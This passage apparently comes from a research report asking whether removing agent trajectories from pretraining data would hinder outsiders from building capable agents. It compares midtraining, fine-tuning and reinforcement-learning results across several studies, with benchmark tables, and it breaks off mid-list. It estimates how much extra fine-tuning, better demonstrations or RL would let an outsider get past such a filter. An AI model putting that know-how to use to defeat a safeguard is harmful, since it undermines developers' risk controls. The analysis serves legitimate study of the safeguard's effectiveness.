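Singhal and colleagues found that 100 billion tokens of midtraining lowered Decisive-Action BPB (bits per byte) from 0.171 to 0.144. For a 1,000-byte action, that is a drop from 171 bits to 144. Each one-bit drop doubles the probability, so midtraining made that exact action 2²⁷ (about 134 million) times as likely. But after identical fine-tuning, the midtrained model scored only 3.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, at 64.1% against 60.7%.

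The factor of 134 million is large mainly because the action is long. If a token averages four bytes, the action has 250 tokens, and making each one about 8% more likely makes the whole action 134 million times more likely. Even after that increase, the action's probability is 2⁻¹⁴⁴, so the model would practically never write it word for word.

A model doesn't need to predict the agent's exact action to solve the task, because many other actions would also work. In the basket example, an agent could replace the whole loop with `return sum(prices)` and pass the same tests. Some of the 27 bits may also come from how the agent words its explanation or names things, which has little to do with finding the fault. Yu and colleagues found that BPB is poor at separating good actions from bad ones. When they chose the option with the lowest BPB in each DeepSWE multiple-choice question, they got 26.9%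 right on average, barely better than guessing.

An average can also hide which tasks improved. A mean saving of 27 bits could be 54 bits on half the tasks and nothing on the rest. If the model would have learned to solve the first half from fine-tuning anyway, its final score would not change.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop a theory of this problem, on which Yu and colleagues based their tests. The theory concerns coverage, meaning whether a model gives good responses enough probability for them to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. If π is a source of good responses y to a prompt x, and π̂ is the model, they define

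Cov_N = Pr[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N].

Coverage is the share of responses from π that the model makes at least N times less likely than π does, so lower is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that picking the best of about N attempts works well if and only if coverage is low. The average difference in log-probability generally grows with the length of the response, but coverage doesn't have to. In their experiments on a small graph puzzle, the average difference kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

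Fine-tuning both models on agent runs can narrow the difference further, because the model that started with a higher BPB can learn much of the same wording and routine from those runs.

### Do NVIDIA's two results conflict?

Singhal and colleagues tracked four measures of the base model during midtraining: Decisive-Action BPB, BPB on code repositories, RepoBench, and a test of rebuilding a file from its history. All four improved, and Decisive-Action BPB was the most closely related to results after post-training. But the team concluded that none of the four tracked those results closely enough to choose between training recipes. They compared recipes by giving each model the same fine-tuning.

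This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result because their task was easier. The final scores of their ten models span 42 points, while two versions of a midtraining recipe may differ by two or three, which is about the size of the noise. A test accurate to within five points could rank the ten models reasonably well and still be useless for choosing between the recipes.

In the longer midtraining run, Decisive-Action BPB fell only slightly between 100 and 500 billion tokens, from 0.144 to 0.140. Over the same range, the score after fine-tuning rose by 0.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 5.4 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The small change in BPB is consistent with the small gain on Verified but did not predict the larger gain on Multilingual.

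A study of filtering would be more like the comparison of recipes, since it would compare two nearly identical models. BPB would probably also exaggerate the filter's effect. A model that has never trained on agent logs should be worse at predicting them, if only because it doesn't know their style, and this would raise its BPB even if it could learn to be an agent just as quickly. An unchanged BPB would be a fairly strong sign that the filter had failed, but if BPB rose, the researcher would still have to retrain the model to find out whether it was harder to train into an agent. Prefix-conditioned pass@K should be less biased in this way because it counts any working solution as correct.

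BPB is more useful for following a single model through training. IQuest Research did this with an open model of 320 billion weights, measuring BPB on held-out agent trajectories during pretraining and midtraining (*IQuest-Q1*, 2026). It also tested "atomic abilities" to find gaps in the model's skills and decide what data to add. A developer can use such signals to adjust a training mix without knowing how many benchmark points a change in each one corresponds to.

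Judging a filter seems to require some retraining. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which individual problems a base model learns to solve through RL. The best predictor was another post-trained version of the same base model. On the two base models tested, its gains had correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 with those of a new run, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best signal from the base model alone. A newly filtered model has no post-trained versions, so the developer would have to make the first one. The cheapest way is probably a short fine-tuning run, like those NVIDIA used to compare its recipes.

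## Does fine-tuning on demonstrations close the gap?

NVIDIA's midtraining study is the closest thing to a direct test. Singhal and colleagues prepared three versions of one base model, only one of them trained on many agent trajectories. They gave all three the same SFT on demonstrations and measured how well each worked as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a three-point gap remained after the longer SFT between a model midtrained with trajectories and one midtrained without them. The gap was much wider in other harnesses. Other teams also found wider gaps when they fine-tuned on fewer or weaker demonstrations.

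### Three versions of one model

The base model was Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its pretraining data included a great deal of ordinary code and writing about software but almost no agent interactions, so the model resembles one whose developer has filtered out agent logs.

The first version went straight from pretraining to SFT. The second had 100 billion tokens of midtraining on pull requests, repositories, code changes, build logs and some of the original pretraining data, but no trajectories. The third also had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, but about a tenth of the mix was trajectories. Comparing the second and third versions is the best way to isolate the effect of the trajectories because both trained for equally long. The first version is less comparable because it trained on fewer tokens and, before SFT,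 only on short passages.

The SFT data contained about 430,000 trajectories from several harnesses, covering software, command-line work, search, customer conversations and office tasks. GLM-5.2, a later model in the GLM-5 series, generated most of them. The team had reserved its best trajectories for SFT and used the rest in midtraining, so the demonstrations were generally better than the data left out of the second version's training.

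The two SFT budgets were 33 billion and 100 billion tokens. For one pass over the 430,000 trajectories to use 100 billion tokens, they would have to average about 233,000 tokens each, close to the maximum passage length of 256,000. Real trajectories are usually much shorter, so the longer SFT run almost certainly went through the data more than once.

| Version | SFT tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
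|---|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 33 billion | 57.1% | 48.6% | 22.1% |
| Midtrained without trajectories | 33 billion | 56.1% | 48.4% | 19.8% |
| Midtrained with trajectories | 33 billion | 57.9% | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| No midtraining | 100 billion | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Midtrained without trajectories | 100 billion | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Midtrained with trajectories | 100 billion | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

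Including the trajectories in midtraining raised scores after the longer SFT by 3.0 points on Verified, 2.5 on Multilingual and 6.6 on Terminal-Bench. Midtraining without them added only about a point on Verified and Multilingual. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern for tool calls, where trajectories helped with multi-turn tasks but plain documents did not.

The 59.7% in the fourth row may be the most important result for the filtering proposal, because that model had almost no agent data in its pretraining and no midtraining, yet became a competent software agent through SFT alone.

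On Verified, much of the remaining gap was in reliability. With three attempts at each task, the version without trajectories solved 72.6% and the version with them solved 73.2%, which narrowed the gap from 3.0 points to 0.6. On Multilingual, the gap narrowed from 2.5 points to 1.3. An outsider with software tests to check the results could therefore make up most of the difference by running the model several times.

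Terminal-Bench is an exception. Even with eight attempts, the version without trajectories solved 34.8% of the tasks, compared with 43.8% for the version with them. But the version with no midtraining solved 44.9%, and it had no more agent data than the one that scored 34.8%. The low score may therefore come from noise, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks, or from harm done by the other midtraining data.

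### Unfamiliar harnesses

All the SWE-bench scores above come from the OpenHands harness. The team also tested the three versions on SWE-bench Verified in five other harnesses after the longer SFT.

| Harness | No midtraining | Midtrained without trajectories | Midtrained with trajectories | Gain from trajectories (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7% | 60.5% | 63.5% | 3.0 |
| Hermes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 6.7 |
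| Claude Code | 46.0% | 50.7% | 60.9% | 10.2 |
| Pi | 45.7% | 48.8% | 59.9% | 11.1 |
| OpenCode | 52.0% | 50.1% | 63.1% | 13.0 |
| Codex | 42.1% | 45.9% | 61.1% | 15.2 |
| Average | 48.1% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 9.9 |

On average, the version without trajectories scored 12.7 points lower in the other five harnesses than in OpenHands, while the version with trajectories scored only 4.5 points lower. SFT seems to have taught both models to work well in OpenHands, but the model with more varied training data was better at applying the skill in other harnesses.

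Part of this advantage may come from familiarity. Codex was the most common harness in an early snapshot of NVIDIA's trajectories, at 19%, and it also shows the largest gain. Familiarity can't easily explain the rest of the advantage. Claude Code accounted for only 1.3% of the snapshot, yet the gain there was 10.2 points. Pi and Hermes do not appear by name, although some of their trajectories could be among those with generic labels. The model probably learned something general about reading and working with new tool definitions. Singhal and colleagues never trained on trajectories from a single harness, so they can't say whether the variety of harnesses mattered or whether trajectories from one harness would have worked as well.

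A filter might therefore make agent skills less portable without doing much to prevent them. An outsider who can use OpenHands would lose little, but the filter would hinder someone more if they needed an agent for unusual tools and had few demonstrations of them. Even then, the version without trajectories solved half the tasks on average. That person could also add demonstrations from the harness they intend to use, but NVIDIA did not test how many would close the gap.

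### How much more fine-tuning the model needs

An outsider can respond to a handicap by fine-tuning for longer. After 100 billion tokens of SFT, the model with no midtraining scored 59.7% on Verified and 55.9% on Multilingual. The model midtrained with trajectories scored 57.9% and 56.8% after 33 billion tokens. With three times as much SFT, the model without midtraining was ahead on Verified and within a point on Multilingual.

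The two midtrained versions allow a more careful estimate of the budget ratio R, using the relation G = b log₂ R, where b is the gain in points per doubling of the SFT budget. Going from 33 billion to 100 billion tokens is about 1.6 doublings. Over that range, the version without trajectories gained 4.4 points on Verified, so b is about 2.75. It was 1.8 points behind after 33 billion tokens, which gives

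R = 2^(1.8 / 2.75) ≈ 1.6.

On Multilingual, b is about 5.4 and the gap was 8.4 points, so R is about 2.9. By this estimate, the outsider would need 52 billion tokens to catch up on Verified and 96 billion on Multilingual, instead of 33 billion. The estimate is rough because it relies on a line through two noisy points. A two-point error in the Verified gap could put R for Verified anywhere from 1 (no handicap) to 2.6.

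A ratio of this size adds time and expense for an outsider who could already afford 33 billion tokens, but it does not stop them from getting the result.

Some evidence suggests a more lasting handicap. When both versions received more SFT, the gap between them narrowed on Multilingual but widened from 1.8 to 3.0 points on Verified and from 0.3 to 6.6 on Terminal-Bench. The change on Verified is small enough to be noise. But Singhal and colleagues also report that the longer SFT was close to saturation, meaning that further training on the same data would add little. If so, the version without trajectories might never reach 63.5% through more SFT on the same data.

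The outsider could still resume midtraining with a similar collection of trajectories, since NVIDIA added them only after pretraining. Leaving trajectories out of pretraining therefore can't stop the outsider from reaching the higher score, but it can make them pay for a second stage of training.

Both of NVIDIA's budgets are large. Even the smaller one, 33 billion tokens, is over 100 times what *Deep Ignorance* used to attack its biology filter. NVIDIA's study does not show how far behind a model pretrained without trajectories would be after a few hundred million tokens, when the gap might be much larger.

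### A longer run and a larger model

In a second experiment, the team midtrained Lightning for up to 500 billion tokens, this time starting from a version that could already handle long passages. After the longer SFT, the model with 500 billion tokens of midtraining beat the one with none by 3.8 points on Verified (64.5% against 60.7%), 7.0 on Multilingual, 3.5 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.0 on Terminal-Bench. The team didn't midtrain a version on the same mix without trajectories, so these are gains from the whole mix.

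The midtrained model also ran out of context less often. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of runs that failed because they filled the 256,000-token context fell from 4.1% to 0.6%. That drop is about as large as the gain in score, though many of those runs would probably have failed anyway.

The team then applied the recipe to Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion for each token. This comparison also tests the whole mix, so it cannot isolate what the trajectories contributed.

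| Benchmark | 33 billion SFT tokens, no midtraining | 33 billion, after 280 billion of midtraining | 100 billion SFT tokens, no midtraining | 100 billion, after 280 billion of midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3% | 72.1% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE | 6.4% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 15.7% |

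On the three SWE-bench tests, midtraining made little difference to Super, and after the longer SFT the midtrained model was slightly worse on two of them. A larger model may need less midtraining before SFT. But the team also used a lower learning rate for Super to protect its general abilities, which may have limited what it learned from midtraining.

On DeepSWE, by contrast, where tasks are long and difficult, midtraining nearly doubled the success rate after the shorter SFT and raised it by a third after the longer one. This fits the earlier argument that missing practice hurts most on long tasks. Longer fine-tuning again made up for much of the missing midtraining. With 100 billion tokens of SFT and no midtraining, Super scored 11.7%, almost the same as the midtrained model after 33 billion tokens of SFT (12.4%).

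The harness effect also appeared in Super. After 65 billion tokens of midtraining and the shorter SFT, the midtrained model was only 0.6 points ahead on Verified in OpenHands. In five other harnesses, it averaged 63.3% against 54.8%, a lead of 8.6 points. The effect is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, since it appeared in two models of different sizes.

### Twenty steps of reinforcement learning

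RL after SFT might erase the remaining gap or enlarge it. The team briefly tested this on two of the fully fine-tuned Lightning models, the one with no midtraining and the one midtrained with trajectories. Each had 20 steps of RL on tasks from 14 environments, including tool use, coding and search. The team kept only tasks that each model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so that both could learn from them.

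| SWE-bench Verified | Before RL | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Midtrained with trajectories | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The midtrained model kept its lead through twenty steps of RL. It also earned slightly higher rewards and broke the required output format about a tenth as often (0.03% of attempts against 0.34%). Neither model improved on its starting score, and twenty steps are too few to show what full RL would do.

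The scores before RL may be more informative than those after it. They come from the same two models that scored 59.7% and 63.5% in the main experiment. When the team retested them with five attempts per task instead of three, the gap shrank from 3.8 points to 2.0 without further training. The 3.0 points credited to the trajectories are therefore just as uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be one point or five.

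Each result also comes from a single training run. All the models belong to the Nemotron family, and the SFT used a strong teacher. An outside group with weaker demonstrations might see a wider gap.

### Better demonstrations

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) shows how much the demonstrations matter. The team took a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model, with and without earlier training on software work, and fine-tuned it on two sets of agent runs. The weaker set was a public collection of about 5,000 runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on artificial bugs. The stronger set had about 18,500 runs by GLM-4.6 on tasks from real pull requests, and every run had passed the tests.

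| Training before the demonstrations | Weaker demonstrations | Stronger demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| The same pull requests plus agent runs | not tested | 58.5% |
| The full training recipe from *Kimi-Dev* | 48.6% | 56.2% |

With the weaker demonstrations, earlier training added 8 to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. With the stronger ones, it added less than two points, and the model trained with the *Kimi-Dev* recipe scored slightly below the plain base model. *Kimi-Dev* reported the 48.6% score, while *daVinci-Dev* measured the others, but a difference in testing is unlikely to explain why a lead of over ten points disappeared.

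Better demonstrations alone raised the plain base model's score by 18.6 points, far more than any earlier training did. The two sets of demonstrations differ in size, teacher and type of task, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered most. Still, collecting better demonstrations looks like a more effective way for an outsider to respond to a filter than trying to reproduce the missing stage of training.

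To isolate the effect of agent runs in midtraining, the team also midtrained models on pull requests from Python projects, with or without 4.5 billion tokens of agent runs, and then fine-tuned them on the stronger demonstrations. The agent runs raised the 72-billion-weight model's score from 56.5% to 57.8%, and a 32-billion-weight model's from 52.9% to 53.6%. These gains are smaller than NVIDIA's, perhaps because the midtraining data already included the successful runs that the team reused for fine-tuning.

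The agent runs mattered much more when the models were not fine-tuned afterwards. The 72-billion-parameter model midtrained on both kinds of data solved 54.8% of the tasks without fine-tuning, and *daVinci-Dev* reports that the models could work as agents at this stage only if their midtraining had included agent runs. Leaving those runs out would at least force an outsider to fine-tune the model before using it as an agent.

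### Learning software repair without an agent loop

*Kimi-Dev* examines whether a model can learn most of what a coding agent needs without practising as one. The model followed a fixed sequence of repair steps, with separate prompts for identifying the files to change, writing the edit, and writing a test that would reproduce the bug. It did not choose tools or decide what to do next.

This training produced the 48-fold reduction in tokens described earlier. With 100 demonstrations, the fully trained version matched the best score that the plain base model reached with all 5,016.

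To see where the improvement came from, the team also fine-tuned both models on all 5,016 demonstrations, ran each three times on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and checked each run after the agent had finished its first repair but before it had tested it. The plain base model's repair was already correct in 484 of its 1,500 runs, and the fully trained model's in 605. By the end of the runs, the base model had gained another 94 successes and the fully trained model another 113. The fully trained model's advantage therefore came mostly from making better first repairs, and only a little from testing and revising them.

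This is discouraging for filtering, because a developer who removed agent logs but kept ordinary training in software repair would keep most of what made this model easy to adapt.

The model's midtraining complicates this result because it included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, in which a model searched and opened files but could not run code. The team repeated these tokens four times, so they made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion midtraining tokens. A thorough filter would have removed them, and the 48-fold difference might then have been smaller.

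Even a 48-fold difference can be small in absolute terms. In the team's tests on two further benchmarks, each fine-tuning run took between several minutes and two hours, and the plain base model came closer to the fully trained one as the number of demonstrations grew. A filter that raised an outsider's training time from a few minutes to two hours would hardly hinder anyone able to run a 72-billion-parameter model. Its effect would depend on whether the outsider could find 5,000 good demonstrations instead of 100.

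### Moving the missing data into fine-tuning

*TrajLong* reports the widest gap. It fine-tuned two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data. One copy had first been midtrained on 40 billion tokens, a quarter of them from raw agent trajectories. The midtrained copy solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 35.9% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 42.1% and 24.2% for the copy with no midtraining.

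A gap of more than 11 points after identical SFT is good evidence that midtraining can matter, but weaker evidence that the trajectories caused the gap. The team did not test a model midtrained only on the other 30 billion tokens, which included code, books and web pages. Midtraining also gave the model practice with passages of up to 256,000 tokens, which would help on long tasks whatever the text was about.

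Software-engineering trajectories also made up only 5,115 of the 1.2 million SFT records and about 10% of the training tokens. This makes the study closer to the *daVinci-Dev* experiment that used weaker demonstrations than to NVIDIA's SFT on 100 billion mostly agentic tokens. In both cases, the model had few software demonstrations to make up for what it had missed.

The team's main method instead turns the trajectories into questions about long documents, such as finding one search result among many similar ones or giving the contents of a file after a series of edits. A model midtrained on these questions scored 54.4% on Verified and 36.4% on Pro, slightly better than one midtrained on the raw logs.

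The experiment most relevant to an outsider put these questions into the SFT data instead, where they made up 30% of the mix. The total number of SFT tokens stayed the same. With no midtraining, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24.2% to 31.1%. This 6.9-point gain is more than half of the 12.2-point gain from midtraining on the same kind of data. An outsider could therefore get much of the benefit of midtraining by changing the fine-tuning data, without adding a separate stage.

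It is not clear whether more SFT would have recovered the rest. The team varied the number of passes through the SFT data only for the midtrained model, whose score on Pro rose from 34.2% after one pass to 36.4% after two and 37.2% after three. The model with no midtraining had only two passes.

Very small models might depend more on seeing trajectories in pretraining, since they have less general ability to draw on. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a Tencent model with 1.96 billion weights, trained from scratch on about 11 trillion tokens. The team built 200 billion tokens of trajectories and used them mainly in the last of four pretraining stages, where they made up about 60% of the data. On GAIA, a test of questions that require web search and other tools, the model scored 33.9% with this stage and 31.1% without it, after the same post-training.

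A gain of 2.8 points is modest for 200 billion tokens of trajectories, and some of it may not come from agent work. About 45 billion of those tokens were mathematical solutions and other reasoning that the team had rewritten into steps such as planning, acting and reflecting. A filter for tool calls and their results would keep most of this material.

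## Does reinforcement learning close the gap?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can show it demonstrations of behaviour it would never have tried. A filter that made good agent behaviour very rare might therefore hinder RL more than SFT.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common RL method for language models, makes this dependence easy to see. The model attempts the same task G times, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward r_i, such as 1 if the software tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

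A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If all G attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, that chance is 81% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, 15% for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and under 2% for one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of models that solve mathematical problems with tools, reports that problems where all 16 attempts failed provided little training signal for RL.

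An outsider can get around this by doing a little SFT first. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trained models to use chemistry software, reports that a base model learned the tool-call format slowly through RL. A short round of SFT beforehand helped at least as much as RL on its own. Most developers run SFT before RL, so the practical question is how much RL can improve a filtered model that has already seen some demonstrations.

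### Can RL create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. If RL only improves reliability, an outsider could not use it to give a model an ability that filtering had kept out.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for the second view. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

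A model with that many attempts might guess the right number. To check this, the team read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The team also found that RL made a model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. During training, its average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve in at least one of 256 attempts fell.

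SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had the opposite effect and widened the range of problems the model could solve. This half of the result matters more for filtering, because outsiders can use both methods.

Later studies of mathematics mostly agree. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that a better way of drawing answers from a base model, without any further training, nearly matched RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. The study did find a modest real improvement in reasoning when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau.

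*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) examines why many reasoning models write "wait" when they notice a mistake. RL raised one 32-billion-weight Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 10.8% to 91.4%, although the low starting score was partly due to the prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. RL made the word more common in models that already used it, but rarely introduced it. The exception was a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that had used the word once in 434,190 tokens before RL and used it about 126 times as often afterwards.

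If the same is true of agent habits, RL would seldom restore a habit that filtering had removed. But the 32-billion-parameter model learned to solve the problems without the habit, and a filtered agent might also find other ways to complete its tasks.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample to Yue and colleagues. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every puzzle in a synthetic family, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. RL can take a model from no measurable success to complete success, at least on a narrow family of puzzles with a training procedure designed for the purpose. The model had also already been instruction-tuned.

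*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps to reconcile these results because its experiments controlled the models' training data from the start of pretraining. RL added new abilities only when the training tasks were slightly too hard for the model, not far out of reach. To carry a skill over to an unfamiliar setting, a model needed some exposure to that setting in pretraining, but a small amount was enough. This suggests that a filter would have to remove almost all agent data to be effective, since a few surviving logs might give RL enough to build on.

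### Does the limit apply to agents?

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might get past the limit if the model could interact with an environment over many turns. An agent can use one result to decide what to look up next, and repeated guessing cannot replace that. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a search tool. In 100 of the questions, the second search depended on the result of the first. For example, the agent had to find out who directed a film before it could look up the director's nationality.

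With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the original model could solve 77 of these questions and the RL-trained model could solve 81, having gained five and lost one. The team concludes that RL expands what agents can do, but a split at least this uneven among six changed questions would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On a control set of 100 mathematics problems, where the model had no tool, three became solvable after RL and three stopped being solvable.

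The difference between RL and SFT was clearer. A third version of the model, fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations of the same training questions, could solve only 73 questions. Nine questions were solvable after RL but not after SFT, and only one the other way round. The demonstrations seem to have made the model's searches too uniform. Over 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 45 after RL. A few hundred demonstrations of one style of work can thus narrow the range of approaches an agent tries, and an outsider who relied on SFT alone might end up with a less capable agent.

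Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain from RL to a shift towards strategies that the model already used occasionally. They argue that RL can extend a model's abilities in this way only if the model already uses those strategies, however rarely. This is close to Yue and colleagues' position. The two groups differ mainly over whether to call it a new ability when a model learns to combine rare behaviours into a success it almost never achieved before.

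Filtering could stop RL from closing the gap only if it left the model almost never succeeding at agent tasks. Even then, training on demonstrations could make the model succeed often enough for RL to improve it further.

### Yandex's comparison

While developing its AliceAI base model, released in November 2026, Yandex ran a comparison very close to the one needed to evaluate filtering. It gave models pretrained with and without agentic data the same initial SFT, then ran RL on both. The model with agentic data trained more stably and reached a higher level.

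Yandex gives no figures for this comparison. It does not report how long the team ran RL, how many times it repeated the run or how far apart the models were beforehand. The result suggests that RL did not erase the advantage of agentic data, but it does not show whether the gap grew, shrank or stayed the same.

The company does report how much individual kinds of agentic data helped. It built 10,000 questions, each designed to require at least eight web searches, and generated about 1 billion tokens of trajectories from them. Adding the trajectories raised the score on BrowseCompPlus, a test of online research, by about 3 points. Software-engineering data added 7 points on an internal test of single steps in agent work and 3 points on a software-engineering evaluation. Some of that data was produced without an agent loop, so the software-engineering gains are not due to trajectories alone.

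In the same report, Yandex tested the model before and after its last pretraining stage, with the same SFT each time, and the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% to 54.2%. That stage used 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agentic data combined. The model also improved at mathematics. The share of problems it solved within 32 attempts on AIME 2026, a difficult school competition, rose from 33.3% to 96.7%. Better reasoning probably helps a model find faults in code, so a developer who removed only the agentic data should expect to lose less than the full 23.2 points. If the 3-point gain from software data was on the same benchmark, that data accounts for roughly an eighth of the rise.

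### RL with and without midtraining

Jiang and colleagues provide the numbers that Yandex leaves out, although for much smaller models and with a less direct comparison. They took Qwen base models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights and midtrained a copy of each on their 20.3 billion tokens of tool-use data. All four models then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples from *TOUCAN*, followed by the same RL in 526 simulated environments. The RL lasted only 64 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, for a total of about 33,000 attempts.

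The table gives each score after SFT and then after RL. For tau2-bench and MCP-Universe, it is the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark and model size | No midtraining | With midtraining | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 4 billion | 39.73% → 39.51% | 50.25% → 54.18% | 10.5 → 14.7 |
| BFCL, 8 billion | 47.62% → 45.79% | 51.12% → 55.12% | 3.5 → 9.3 |
| tau2-bench, 4 billion | 8.54% → 13.04% | 12.23% → 19.96% | 3.7 → 6.9 |
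| tau2-bench, 8 billion | 10.43% → 17.63% | 14.75% → 21.31% | 4.3 → 3.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 4 billion | 1.68% → 2.23% | 5.03% → 10.06% | 3.4 → 7.8 |
| MCP-Universe, 8 billion | 3.35% → 5.03% | 3.91% → 9.50% | 0.6 → 4.5 |

RL widened the gap in five of the six comparisons. This is the best published support for the idea that a model pretrained without tool-use data gains less from RL.

RL appears to have had no effect on the overall BFCL scores of the models without midtraining because those scores combine gains with losses. On multi-turn tasks, RL raised the smaller model from 15.50% to 19.00% and the larger one from 25.25% to 29.25%. But the larger model lost 11.6 points on single-turn requests from real users and 12.2 points on a test for hallucinated tool calls. The midtrained models kept their scores on the single-turn requests and improved on the hallucination test. Midtraining may therefore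 have helped mainly by keeping the models from forgetting other skills while they trained on multi-turn tasks, which would fit Yandex's remark about stability.

On tau2-bench, RL clearly helped the models without midtraining. It raised the larger one to 17.63%, above the 14.75% that its midtrained counterpart had reached with SFT alone. With four attempts at each task, RL narrowed the gap between the two larger models from 6.8 points to 1.4. After RL, the smaller model without midtraining scored 31.0% on the airline tasks, the best of the four 4-billion-parameter versions, compared with 20.0% for the version with midtraining and RL. But its score on the telecom tasks fell to zero.

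The midtrained models' gains were uneven too. On MCP-Universe, most of the improvement from RL came from financial analysis, where the smaller model went from 12.5% to 37.5% and the larger from 10.0% to 30.0%. No version of either model solved any web-search tasks. With pass rates this low, a few tasks can change the size of the gap considerably, and each score comes from one training run.

Jiang and colleagues also tracked the rewards that the models earned during RL. The midtrained models started higher and improved faster, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. The gap in benchmark scores still remained. The models without midtraining had apparently learned to work in the training environments, but were worse at applying what they had learned to other tools. NVIDIA found a similar weakness when it compared harnesses after SFT, and Singhal and colleagues also saw the midtrained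 model keep its lead in their twenty-step RL check.

For an outsider who wants an agent for one job, the reward curves may matter more than the benchmarks. Someone who can build a realistic training environment for that job could get nearly the same performance from either model. The handicap would be greater for someone who wants a general agent that can handle unfamiliar tools.

### What the trajectories contributed

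A filter on agentic data would remove only part of what Jiang and colleagues added, because the corpus also contains manuals, web pages and ordinary code. The models without midtraining also trained on 20 billion fewer tokens. Their SFT-only comparison of parts of the corpus covered BFCL as a whole and tau2-bench, in addition to the multi-turn scores given earlier.

| Midtraining data | BFCL overall | tau2-bench |
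|---|---|---|
| None | 39.73% | 8.54% |
| General data, about 20 billion tokens | 43.10% | 7.37% |
| Documents and code about tools | 42.30% | 7.30% |
| The same, plus examples written from the documents | 44.66% | 8.99% |
| Documents and code, plus trajectories based on real tools | 47.59% | 4.23% |
| The complete corpus | 50.25% | 12.23% |

The documents and code account for only 2.6 of the 10.5 points gained on BFCL, and general data with no special relevance to tools did slightly better. On tau2-bench, the documents did not help. As with the multi-turn scores, the gains came mainly from the synthetic material. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to remove trajectories and keep the manuals.

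Trajectories based on real tools gave the largest single gain on BFCL but halved the tau2-bench score. Only the complete corpus improved every measure. The synthetic material also includes many short questions and answers about how to use a tool, which a filter for full trajectories would miss.

This experiment stopped at SFT, so it doesn't show which data made RL work better. The trajectories may explain most of the extra gap after RL, since they gave the models practice in multi-turn work. To confirm this, Jiang and colleagues would need to repeat the RL with the version trained on documents alone.

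### Learning to call tools without demonstrations

If RL can teach tool use from scratch, an outsider may not need demonstrations. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) credits Search-R1 (2025) with introducing multi-turn RL for calling tools such as a search engine. Researchers have since found ways to deal with the fact that models rarely succeed early in training.

In Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, the model writes its own exercises. The method starts with two copies of one model. The first copy, the Generator, invents a user's request, a list of tools and the correct call. The second copy, the Solver, sees the request and the tools and has to produce the call. Training then alternates between them:

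1. The Solver tries each new exercise eight times. The Generator earns the most for exercises that the Solver gets right between 25% and 75% of the time, and earns nothing for difficulty if the Solver always fails.
2. The trained Generator writes 10,000 exercises, and the software keeps 2,000 of them, ordered from easy to hard.
3. The Solver trains on these and receives partial credit for choosing the right tool, the right argument names and the right values.

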